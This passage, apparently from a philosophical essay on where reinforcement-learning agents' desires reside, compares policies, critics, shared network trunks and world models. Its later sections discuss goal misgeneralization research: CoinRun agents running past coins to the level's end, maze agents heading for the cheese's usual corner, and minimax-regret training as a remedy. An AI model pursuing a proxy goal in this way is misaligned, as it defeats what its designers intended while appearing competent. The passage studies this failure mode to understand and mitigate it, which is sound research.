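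The argument also fits some agents better than others. Spurrett counts a policy as a set of preferences because it ranks actions, but describes preferences as states that approximately represent expected utilities. A deep Q-network's action values fit that description. The trained corridor policy ranks right above left in every square, but it does not represent how much moving right is worth. Its probability of moving right is close to 1 throughout, while the value of doing so ranges from 0.729 to 1. The policy would therefore be of little use for comparing the coin with a reward the agent had not met in training.

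Even if preferences came first, some desires may still need a model. Spurrett calls preferences minimal or proto-desires and distinguishes them from the goal-representing states that, with beliefs, explain a person's intentional actions. A preference for moving right over moving left is about actions, and we can have it without any view about where moving right leads. Devaluation experiments test for something closer to an attitude towards the outcome itself.

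### Part of the desire, or the belief beside it?

If a desire for an outcome needs a model, the model might be part of the desire or a belief that works with it. The usual distinction between beliefs and desires favors the second view. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) describe belief-like representations as defining which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like ones as defining which are most valuable. Rusanen and colleagues similarly treat an agent's values as representing its goals, and its forward model, which predicts the results of actions, as representing future states.

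One reason to accept this division is that agents with opposite aims can make the same predictions. An agent that seeks the coin and one that avoids it can both predict that moving right from square 4 leads to square 5. A desire can also stay the same when the model changes. If someone built a wall across the corridor and opened a side passage to square 5, a planner would change its route and still pursue the coin. Nora would likewise still want tea after learning that her kettle was broken.

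The first argument for including the model is that it supplies the desire's content. A value has to be the value of something, and in a planner the model represents the outcome being valued. Without the model, nothing would connect the number 1 to the coin. The model also determines what the agent wants as a means. With the wall between squares 4 and 5, a planner would no longer have any reason to go to square 4.

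The point about means is weak, because our beliefs also determine what we want as a means, and we don't count those beliefs as parts of our desires. The point about content is stronger, but it shows only that the desire needs a representation of the outcome, not that it includes every prediction about how to get there. Nora's desire for tea and her belief that there is tea in the cupboard both involve the thought of tea, but that doesn't make the belief part of the desire.

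The model's predictions of reward are harder to classify. In R-Max, a method that Butlin describes, an agent keeps one table of which states follow its actions and another of how much reward to expect in each state. The first table is clearly like a set of beliefs. The second also contains predictions that the agent can correct, but we devalued the coin by changing an entry in this table. The entry pairs an outcome with a value, and the planner pursues or avoids the outcome accordingly. Such an entry seems closer to a desire with content than anything in the corridor agent's policy or critic.

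Research on rats supports treating the value of an outcome as a separate state. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, as in Dayan's example, making rats less hungry reduced their lever pressing only if they had already eaten the food pellets when less hungry. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) uses experiments like this to argue, against Schroeder, that basic drives such as hunger are not desires, because drives and desires affect action differently.

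On this account, the belief-like part of a model-based agent is its record of what leads to what, and the best candidate for its desire is the value it gives to an outcome the model represents. The two are easy to tell apart in R-Max, which keeps transitions and rewards in separate tables. In MuZero, a single network predicts both the next state and the reward, so the same weights may contribute to both.

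## Where does one component end and another begin in a trained network?

The corridor agent keeps its policy in one table and its critic in another, so we can delete either without changing the other. Most modern agents use neural networks, and in many of these the policy and the critic share most of their weights. Before we can say that such an agent's desires lie in one component, we need a way to decide which parts of the network belong to which component.

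### How a shared trunk works

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn its input into a new list of numbers, or features. In an agent with a shared trunk, a single series of layers turns the observation into features, and two small output layers, called heads, both take these features as input. The policy head outputs a probability for each action, and the value head outputs an estimate of future reward.

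In the Atari agents from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that use PPO or A2C, both actor–critic algorithms, the policy and critic share every layer except their output heads. If the last shared layer had 256 features and there were 15 possible actions, the value head would need only 257 parameters and the policy head 3,855. The shared layers often have hundreds of thousands of parameters or more.

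Training changes each weight in the direction that improves some measure of performance. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, a network with shared weights needs one measure that covers both the policy and the critic. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) writes it as a quantity to maximize:

J = L_policy − c₁L_value + c₂H

L_policy is higher when the policy favors actions that turned out better than expected. L_value is half the squared gap between the critic's estimate and its target. H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, and including it encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. Engineers choose c₁ and c₂, the weights on the last two terms.

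The critic's errors change the trunk through L_value, and the policy depends on the trunk's output. Suppose the trunk multiplies an input of 1 by a single weight, also 1. The value head multiplies the resulting feature by 0.5, so the critic's estimate is 0.5. The policy head multiplies the same feature by 2 to score moving right. If moving left scores 0, the probability of moving right is 0.88. If the critic's target is 1, c₁ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, correcting the critic raises the trunk's weight to 1.125. The score for moving right rises to 2.25 and its probability to 0.90, with no change to the policy head and no contribution from L_policy. If the policy head had multiplied the feature by −2, the same correction would have lowered the probability of moving right from 0.12 to 0.10.

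In the corridor, the critic can affect the policy only through the temporal-difference error. A shared trunk gives it a second route, because the critic's corrections to the trunk also change the policy's features, whether or not the last action was good. Sharing a trunk also makes it ambiguous what counts as deleting the critic after training. An engineer can remove the value head without changing the agent's behavior, but the features that the critic's errors helped form remain in the trunk.

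### Why engineers share or separate networks

Sharing a network between the policy and the critic saves computation and lets the policy use features learned through the critic's training. These features can help a lot, because the policy's own training signal is noisy and often sparse. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) compared shared and separate networks for PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and found that separate networks did much worse. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports that the separate networks showed no sign of progress on many of the games.

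But sharing can also let the critic's training interfere with the policy's. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in simulated robots. When corrections from both the policy and the critic reached a shared transformer, they kept growing and performance collapsed. Blocking the critic's corrections or giving the policy and critic separate transformers made training stable.

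Cobbe and colleagues' solution, called PPG, uses separate networks but adds a second value head to the policy network. For most of training, the policy learns without this head. Occasionally, the head is trained to predict value, which changes the policy's features, while a penalty keeps the policy's choices close to what they were. PPG learned faster than ordinary PPO on nearly every game. A single-network version did almost as well by blocking the critic's corrections to the trunk while the policy was learning. The improvement apparently depended on which errors changed which weights, and when, rather than on the number of networks.

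The extra value head is a hard case for the view that desires lie in value estimates. It learns to estimate value, but the agent's choices and temporal-difference errors don't depend on those estimates. Cobbe and colleagues write that it has "no other purpose" than to train the policy's features.

Raileanu and Fergus were more concerned with how agents cope with new levels. In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two levels start with essentially the same scene, but one has a black background and takes an agent 24 steps to finish, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. The best first move is the same in both, but with a discount factor of 0.999, the starting position is worth about 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The agent can't see how long a level is, so an accurate critic has to recognize the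 level, perhaps by its background. In a shared network, the policy may rely on the same features and then make mistakes when the background is new.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained separate networks and had the policy network also predict each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior in that state. Advantage provides a useful training signal but depends less on the length of the level than value does. On a scale where PPO scores 100, their method scored 162 on new levels and PPG scored 152. PPG scored higher on the training levels, 145 to 131. Having the policy network predict value instead of advantage lowered scores on new levels, which supports their explanation.

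They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because adding levels could make values harder to predict and behavior more general even if neither caused the other. Their design is still in use, for example in *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026). Although it uses separate networks, it doesn't fully separate their functions, since the policy network also learns to evaluate actions.

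### What policies and critics learn on their own

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined which features the actor and critic each learn when they have separate networks. They trained agents on Procgen with PPO, PPG and DCPG, a close variant of PPG, using both shared and separate networks. They trained each agent on 200 levels of a game, then tested it on new ones. They also studied separate networks in four simulated control tasks with distracting videos played over the images.

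To compare the features, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. They measured four kinds:

- Level information is how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is in.
- Value information is how much they reveal about the reward the agent went on to collect.
- Action information is how much the features at two successive moments reveal about the action taken between them.
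- Succession information is how much the features at one moment reveal about those at the next.

The table shows how each kind changed in PPO agents on Procgen when the policy and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| Information about | Policy's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| The training level | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken | +23% | −48% |
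| Which states follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The policy's features lost almost all their information about which states follow each other, while the critic's ended up with more than four times as much as the shared features. The percentages don't show the starting amounts, so we can't compare the sizes of the changes between rows. But the direction of each change is clear, and the other two algorithms showed similar specialization.

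The critic's features carry a lot of information about what comes next, but they are more like a forecast of what usually happens under the current policy than a world model. A world model has to predict what different actions would lead to, and the critic's features lost nearly half their information about actions. The forecast alone wouldn't be enough to choose an action.

Separate networks also improved PPO's scores on training levels and new ones, and outperformed shared networks that had four times as many weights. This seems to contradict the earlier result from Cobbe and colleagues. The training schedule may explain the difference, because Garcin and colleagues trained the separate policy once on each batch of data and the separate critic nine times, while they trained the shared network three times on each batch for both.

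They also prove a limit on how much worse an agent can do on the full range of levels than on its training levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / N)

Here I is the amount of information the policy's features contain about the level, N is the number of training levels, and D is a constant that depends on how large the values can be. If nothing else changes, cutting I by 20 percent lowers the limit by about 11 percent. The actual gap may be much smaller than the limit, since the features can contain information about the level that the policy doesn't use.

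### The assembly line

To explain why the policy and critic specialize, Garcin and colleagues imagine an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It can see the specifications, all the parts on the line and the part it is inspecting. It accepts or rejects each part and gets more reward for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

The best policy only has to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic has to estimate how much reward is still to come, which depends on how many parts are left. If the agent never makes a mistake, each correct decision is worth 1, and there is no discounting, then the value with three parts left is 3 whether the next part is good or defective.

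The smallest set of features sufficient for the critic therefore omits the information the policy needs most, which is whether a part is good or defective. An agent with only the critic's features would have to treat all parts alike, and in this example it would do best to reject them all so that the episode didn't end early. Similarly, the two situations the policy distinguishes don't indicate how many parts remain.

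Garcin and colleagues conclude that a single representation generally can't be optimal for both the policy and the critic. This depends on their definition of "optimal", which requires a representation to support the best possible performance while distinguishing as few situations as possible. If there are at most three parts left, the policy needs to distinguish two situations and the critic three. A shared representation with all six combinations would support the best performance from both, but it would be larger than either needs. A shared network therefore needn't perform badly, but it might if it has too little room for all the distinctions or if the policy starts to rely on those it doesn't need.

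In this example, the critic's features could encode how well the task is going without identifying a defective part, while the policy's features could encode what to do without encoding how good the outcome is likely to be. If wanting something requires both distinguishing it from other things and valuing it, neither set of features would be enough alone.

### A separate critic still affects the policy

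The table shows that the separate policy had 37 percent more value information than the shared network, which is puzzling because nothing trained the separate policy to predict value. The critic's ability to extract this information might have transferred to the policy through the signal that trains it. Or the critic might have led the policy into situations with more value information to extract.

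The evidence favors the second explanation. The agents' observations contained more value information when the networks were separate, but the policy extracted about the same share of it, 90 percent compared with 89 percent in the shared network. A separate critic therefore still affects which data the policy gathers and learns from. In another experiment, the researchers gave the critic an extra training objective that emphasizes differences in value. The observations then usually contained more value information, though this kind of influence generally made performance worse.

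### Policies inside world models

World-model agents add another overlap. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which has a world model, an actor and a critic. The world model combines the latest observation with a memory of earlier ones to form an internal state. The actor and critic receive only this state as input, and they learn from sequences of states and rewards generated by the world model. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control, uses the same arrangement as its main example of model-based learning.

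DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it acts. To choose actions, it needs the parts of the world model that form its internal state, but removing the reward predictor wouldn't immediately change its behavior. Suppose it had learned to collect a coin, and someone then changed the reward predictor to give the coin a value of −1. The actor would still go for the coin at first, but if it continued training in imagination, it could learn to avoid the coin without touching it again. This puts DreamerV3 between the frozen corridor policy, whose behavior never changes, and the planner, whose behavior changes at once.

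It is also hard to say what produced the internal state that the actor reads. Predicting reward and value helps shape it during training, and so does reconstructing the agent's observations. When Hafner and colleagues blocked each influence in turn, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which has nothing to do with what is good or bad for the agent.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Its policy is a small head on the world model's own transformer. The transformer first learns to predict video, and then also to predict recorded actions and rewards. In the final stage, reinforcement learning changes only the policy and value heads, and the transformer stays fixed. The policy can use the world model's features, but the network is designed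 so that the agent's current task can affect the world model's predictions only through the agent's actions. This gives the world model a fairly clear boundary, even though the policy depends on it for nearly everything.

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) points out that a language model's policy and world model are the same model, so there is no boundary between them. We can still distinguish models by what they model. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Rosas (2026) contrasts models that predict observations from actions, models that predict actions from observations, and joint models of both. Rosas proves that the states of an ideal joint model determine those of an environment model, provided that the environment model covers only the kinds of interaction that actually occur. A single network could therefore serve as both a policy and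 a world model without keeping them in separate places.

### Four ways to count

There are at least four ways to divide a network into components. We can trace back from each output, group weights by the loss that trains them, look for where the network carries certain information, or change parts and see what happens. These give different answers even for an ordinary PPO agent with a shared trunk:

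| Criterion | Number of components | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Two, which overlap | The trunk with the policy head, and the trunk with the value head |
| Training loss | Three | The policy head, the value head, and a trunk that both losses train |
| Information carried | One main component | The trunk, which has information about both value and action |
| Effect on behavior when altered, with learning off | One | The trunk with the policy head, since changing the value head does nothing |

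If learning is still on, changing the value head eventually changes behavior too, so the last criterion would also count the critic.

The second criterion, training loss, can give different answers for networks with the same layout. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation agent for industrial sites, has a shared trunk but blocks the critic's corrections from reaching it. By this criterion, the trunk belongs to the policy and the critic is only a small head. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Stooke, Lee and colleagues trained their agents' image-processing layers only to match observations from nearby moments, without using rewards. Those layers therefore belong to neither the policy nor the critic, though both depend on them. These agents did about as well as ordinary ones or better in most of the environments tested.

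Even when the policy and critic are separate networks, the information they carry is a poor guide to where one component ends and the other begins. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments with PPO, the separate policy network extracted 90 percent of the available value information and the critic 94 percent. If every part that carries information about value counted as a critic, the policy network would be one too. A network may also carry such information without it affecting what the agent does.

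### What remains of the policy and the critic

If "the policy" means everything that turns observations into action probabilities, and "the critic" means everything that turns observations into value estimates, then both include the shared trunk. Most of the network's weights then belong to both, so for most of the network it makes little sense to say that a desire lies in the policy and not in the critic. We could instead identify the policy and the critic with their heads, but a head only weighs features that other layers have produced, so it is implausible that a head alone is the whole realizer of a desire.

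The policy and critic remain distinct roles even when they share weights. If one person is both treasurer and secretary of a club, we can still ask which post requires paying the bills. The policy and critic can also diverge in practice, as they did in the video game CoinRun. But when they share weights, we can no longer assume that each role has its own part of the network, which made it seem easy to ask which part contained the desire.

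A functionalist has reason to prefer the last of the four criteria because it tests what each part causes. Output layers show how engineers label a network, and training losses show how its weights were formed, but neither shows what a part does now. Training losses would matter more to someone who thinks a desire depends on its history.

When the policy and critic share a trunk, a single feature can affect both the agent's choice and the critic's estimate, and through that estimate what the agent learns. If the feature responds to coins, it might look like a localized desire for coins. Sharing therefore doesn't necessarily support the view that desires are spread across components. It could even revive the common-cause argument, which failed for the corridor agent because the temporal-difference error doesn't cause its present actions.

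But the feature might only detect a coin. Our eyes also affect what we do, what we enjoy and what we learn, and nobody thinks our desires are in them. To tell whether the feature is part of the agent's desire or only detects the coin, we would have to change it and see whether the agent started to pursue something else or acted as though the coin had moved.

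## Do policies and value functions go wrong in the same way when conditions change?

An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to be wherever the coin usually is may behave identically during training. Researchers can try to tell them apart by altering a feature inside the network, or by changing the environment and observing both the policy and the critic. After such a change, the policy's choices show what the agent now heads for, and the critic's estimates show where it now predicts reward. If a single state both drove the agent's actions and evaluated its prospects, we might expect the policy and the critic to go wrong together.

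### Goal misgeneralization

An agent may fail in new conditions because its skills no longer work there, as when a robot trained on flat floors falls over on gravel. Or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization.

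Under their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its behavior looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a device, meaning any fixed rule that turns observations into actions. We compare the two explanations by calculating how probable the agent's path would be if the agent had a goal drawn at random from a list, and how probable the path would be if the agent followed a rule drawn at random.

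Suppose the trained corridor agent walks from square 1 to square 5 after someone has removed the coin. If each of the five squares is equally likely to be the goal, and an agent always heads straight for its goal, this walk has a probability of 1/5, or 0.2. A device that picks left or right separately in each of the first four squares could follow 16 different rules. Only one produces the walk, so the probability is 1/16, or about 0.06, and the goal is the better explanation. But if the device can't distinguish the squares, it has only two possible rules, "always left" and "always right". The probability then rises to 0.5, and the walk no longer counts as pursuing a goal. Whether it counts therefore depends on what we assume a device can observe.

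Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on paths they constructed in a simple grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. They didn't apply it to their trained game-playing agents, for which it would be very hard to compute. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how little reward counts as low.

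The definition covers only policies. A critic takes no actions, so it has no trajectory to explain. We use the word more loosely when we say that a critic has misgeneralized.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 different levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

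The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. They missed it slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin seems to have had a small effect on the policy.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The 100,000 levels already varied in most respects, which was enough to teach the agents to deal with obstacles. But without variation in the coin's position, nothing in training favored seeking the coin over going right.

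In other games, too, agents pursued something that had been correlated with reward in training. Agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce collected far more keys than they could use once keys were plentiful.

### What the critic valued

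Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic in CoinRun. They gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged its value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also measured how strongly each part of an image affected the estimate. The wall at the end had at least as much effect as the coin, though this method couldn't rule out that the coin had some effect.

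So far, the policy and critic seem to have failed in the same way, since both responded to the end of the level and hardly at all to the coin. To see whether the two would behave differently, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable and let the agent continue. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell after the agent passed through. Yet the agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

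| Situation | Did it occur in training? | Critic's estimate | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end wall, with the coin there | Yes | High | Moves right and takes the coin |
| At the end wall, with no coin | No | About as high | Moves right |
| Earlier in the level, with a coin nearby | No | No higher than without the coin | Usually runs past |
| Beyond the permeable wall | No | Lower than just before the wall | Keeps moving right |

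The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses CoinRun to explain goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description fits the agent's behavior when the wall is solid. But when the wall isn't solid, the agent walks past that location, which it would have no reason to do if it wanted to be there, so "moves right" describes the policy better.

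According to the paper's appendix, the policy and critic share a convolutional network, a type suited to images, so they didn't behave differently as a result of being separate networks. They received the same features but used them differently. Sharing a network evidently doesn't ensure that a policy and critic will respond alike in new conditions.

### Did the policy and critic learn different goals?

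Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy learned the goal of moving right, while the critic learned the goal of reaching the wall. They call the policy's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that moving right was an unreliable stand-in for reaching the wall, which was itself an unreliable stand-in for reaching the coin. They argue that if the policy had generalized consistently with the critic, the agent would have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

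I don't think the experiment supports the claim about the critic's goal. A critic predicts reward, and throughout training an agent just to the left of the wall was about to collect a coin worth 10, so a high estimate there was correct. Without the coin, the same estimate is a false prediction based on what happened in training. It doesn't show that the critic, or the agent, wanted to be at the wall.

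The agent also couldn't act on the estimate, because its policy doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions. It therefore wasn't overriding the critic's estimate when it kept walking. A deep Q-network or a planner might have stopped where the estimates were highest.

Neither component was trained on what lay beyond the wall, because the episode had always ended at the coin. Nothing had taught the policy to stop there or the critic what the next states were worth. The critic's estimate may have fallen only because the wall was no longer in view ahead.

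The original corridor shows how the policy and critic could diverge without having different goals. The trained policy favors moving right in every square, so the simple rule "move right" fits everything it has learned. The critic can't use a constant rule because its estimates must depend on how close the end is. Suppose we extend the corridor to the right and remove the coin. A policy that follows its simple rule will keep going past the old end, while a critic that tracks the old end will give its highest estimate there. Each extends what it learned in a natural way, but the policy learned which action to take, while the critic learned to estimate future reward. Raileanu and Fergus made a related point about the game Ninja, where an accurate critic needs information about a level's length but the policy doesn't.

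The critic's lack of response to the coin is also hard to interpret, because correct values depend on the agent's own policy. If the agent runs past a coin on a high ledge, an accurate critic should give that coin little weight, even if it would be valuable to an agent that went to get it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) shows how much such forecasts depend on the policy by testing predictions of whether a particular language model would finish a math problem correctly. GPT-5, prompted with a description of the model, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a much smaller critic trained on that model's results. GPT-5's greater mathematical ability evidently wasn't enough to predict how well the other model would do.

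This defense of the CoinRun critic is only partial. The critic gave a high value to the end of a level with no coin, and that estimate was wrong for any policy because there was no reward to collect.

The experiment still shows that we can't infer a policy's behavior in new conditions from its critic, even when the two have learned from the same data and share most of their network. Someone looking only at the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, which it never did. This is a problem for the view that one state both moves the agent and evaluates its prospects. It is less of a problem for the view that the agent's desire lies in the policy, or that the agent has no desire and only a habit of moving right.

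The critic's mistake could matter if learning were switched back on. Suppose its estimate is 9 just before the wall and 5 just beyond. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, walking through without a reward gives an error of 0.999 × 5 − 9, or about −4. This negative error would make the agent less likely to move right at the wall, at least until the critic had learned that no reward was coming. The critic therefore has a tendency to change the agent's behavior, though this tendency had no effect in the experiment.

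### When the critic does better than the policy

Few researchers seem to have tested a policy and critic side by side to see what each responds to in new conditions, as the CoinRun study did. But several recent studies examine the related question of whether a critic can still give good guidance when the policy has started to fail.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They found that the main difficulty was often how the policy extended what it had learned to unfamiliar states, although people usually blame such agents' failures on inaccurate critics. Park and colleagues compared the agents' actions with those of expert policies, both in recorded situations and in situations the agents reached on their own. When the agents then practiced in the environment, their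 actions often improved only in the situations they reached on their own. Their actions in the recorded situations hardly changed, which suggests that the policies had already learned about as much from those as they could.

They then used the critic to correct the policy during testing. Their critic, like a deep Q-network, estimates action values, Q(s, a). The correction is

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

which moves the action a little in the direction that most increases the estimate. If the action is a force of 0.5, the estimate rises by 2 for each extra unit of force, and β is 0.05, the agent applies a force of 0.6 instead. The critic itself stays fixed. This improved performance on many of the tasks, so the critic must have contained useful information that the policy wasn't using.

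Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, found something similar in simulated walking robots. They trained the robots on flat ground, then tested them on rocky or slippery ground or with extra weights attached. During the test, they adjusted the policy to increase a frozen critic's estimates, without giving it any reward. On the roughest ground in one comparison, the average return rose from 7.0 to 9.0. It reached 11.5 when they also focused on situations the critic rated as difficult and discouraged adjustments that relied on overconfident estimates. A real four-legged robot with weights on its legs also improved, from an average score of 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150.

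The change in conditions affected the critic too. Alfarra and colleagues report that simply following its estimates can become unstable when the change is severe. But the estimates were still good enough to improve a policy that was doing badly, so the two components had not failed to the same degree.

These robots had lost some of their skill at walking, and the critic helped restore it. The CoinRun agents had kept their skills, but their critic couldn't have helped them seek the coin because its estimates didn't respond to the coin. A critic trained on the same ambiguous levels as the policy has no independent information about which possible goal was intended.

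### World models and language models

The components may fail more independently if they are trained on different data. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) describes robots that sample several action sequences from a policy, predict the results with a world model, and carry out the sequence that a value model ranks highest. The paper suggests that the three parts "generalize differently" because they learn from different data. The world model can learn from failed attempts and random movements, and the value model from videos of people, so both may handle an object unfamiliar to the policy.

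This can't be the explanation in CoinRun, where the policy and critic learned from the same episodes. But it does suggest that engineers who want a value model to be a useful check on the policy should train it on data that wasn't used to train the policy.

World models can also go wrong by accumulating small errors. *Tape* (2026) tested an agent modeled on DreamerV3 after changing the rules of its environment. Its single-step prediction error rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, but errors grew about fourfold over 16 predicted steps. The agent succeeded in about 3.6 percent of attempts, compared with 18.7 percent for a planner that had the true rules. An agent like this might aim at the right outcome and still fail because it is mistaken about how to get there, so we would hesitate to say that its goal had changed.

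*Bringing Value Models Back* compared two kinds of language-model critic on increasingly unfamiliar problems, one that gives its estimate immediately and one that first reasons in words. The reasoning critic's error was 20 percent lower than the other's on familiar problems, and about 50 percent lower on harder mathematics and on science questions. Both critics predicted the success of the same policy, so how a critic computes its estimates affects how accurate they remain as problems become less familiar. The comparison doesn't show whether the policy went wrong on the same problems.

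### Why agents learn the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach skills that carry over, and that something other than the intended goal must correlate with reward in training but not afterward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that fits more than one goal may produce an agent with the wrong one.

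The goal an agent learns depends partly on which features its network learns most easily. In one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings in mazes, then gave them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. For these agents, shape usually mattered more than color. Both teams used PPO and convolutional networks, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature matters more.

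The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability of choosing one object over another is 0.5 if their scores are equal and about 0.73 if its score is higher by 1. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted, for about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, which object it would choose more often. The training did not require the agents to be consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

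Agents trained to find one object and then another also still favored features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history, using a model with only 10 variables in place of a network with 4.8 million parameters.

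These scores summarize what a policy does, not what a critic estimates. The agents learned with PPO, so they also had critics, and a useful check would be whether a critic gave higher estimates when the agent was near the objects it tended to choose. Close agreement between critics and policies would suggest that CoinRun was unusual, while frequent disagreement would make it much harder to use critics to find out what agents pursue.

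### Minimax regret

The 2 percent result suggests a remedy of including levels where the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behavior, but designers may not know which levels these are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them through the agent's regret, the gap between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent gets. Training would minimize the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels, instead of maximizing the average return over a fixed set of levels.

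Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99 of every 100 training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and a perfect one averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce either mouse. But an adversary could choose only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the corner-seeking mouse would then have a regret of 1.

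Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this in two theorems. Suppose training can stop once a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible, and a proportion α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. The first theorem shows that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. If a proportion β of the deployment levels distinguish the goals, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than C in return on each of them, this policy's average return can be more than βC below the best possible. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

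According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum will also be within ε of the best possible return after deployment, on any mix of the same levels. This holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the mix in deployment.

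The theorem assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels and that the adversary can find them. Experiments in three kinds of maze showed how much the second assumption matters. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in two of the mazes until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. These thresholds suggest that the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun can't be relied on in other environments.

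Training methods that favored high-regret levels usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. For example, when the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods succeeded with only 1 percent distinguishing levels. If the researchers gave it the best possible return for each level, the most flexible method, which also edits levels to create new ones, worked at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

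In practice, a training program has to estimate that return. One method used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level as its estimate, which is inaccurate if the agent has never done well there. In the maze with keys and chests, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on these estimates.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network's predictions might improve the estimates of regret. But in CoinRun, the critic predicted nearly as much reward at the end of a level without a coin as at the end of a level with one. If a critic learns from levels that rarely distinguish the two goals, its predictions may be least reliable on the levels that the adversary needs to find.

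## What goal and value representations have been found inside policy networks?

An agent's behavior in new conditions often fits more than one goal, so researchers have also looked for goals inside the network that chooses its actions. The corridor policy is too simple to contain any, but a policy with millions of parameters could contain goals and other representations that earlier seemed to require a critic or a world model.

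### The maze and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a cheese-seeking agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner of the maze. Its policy is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

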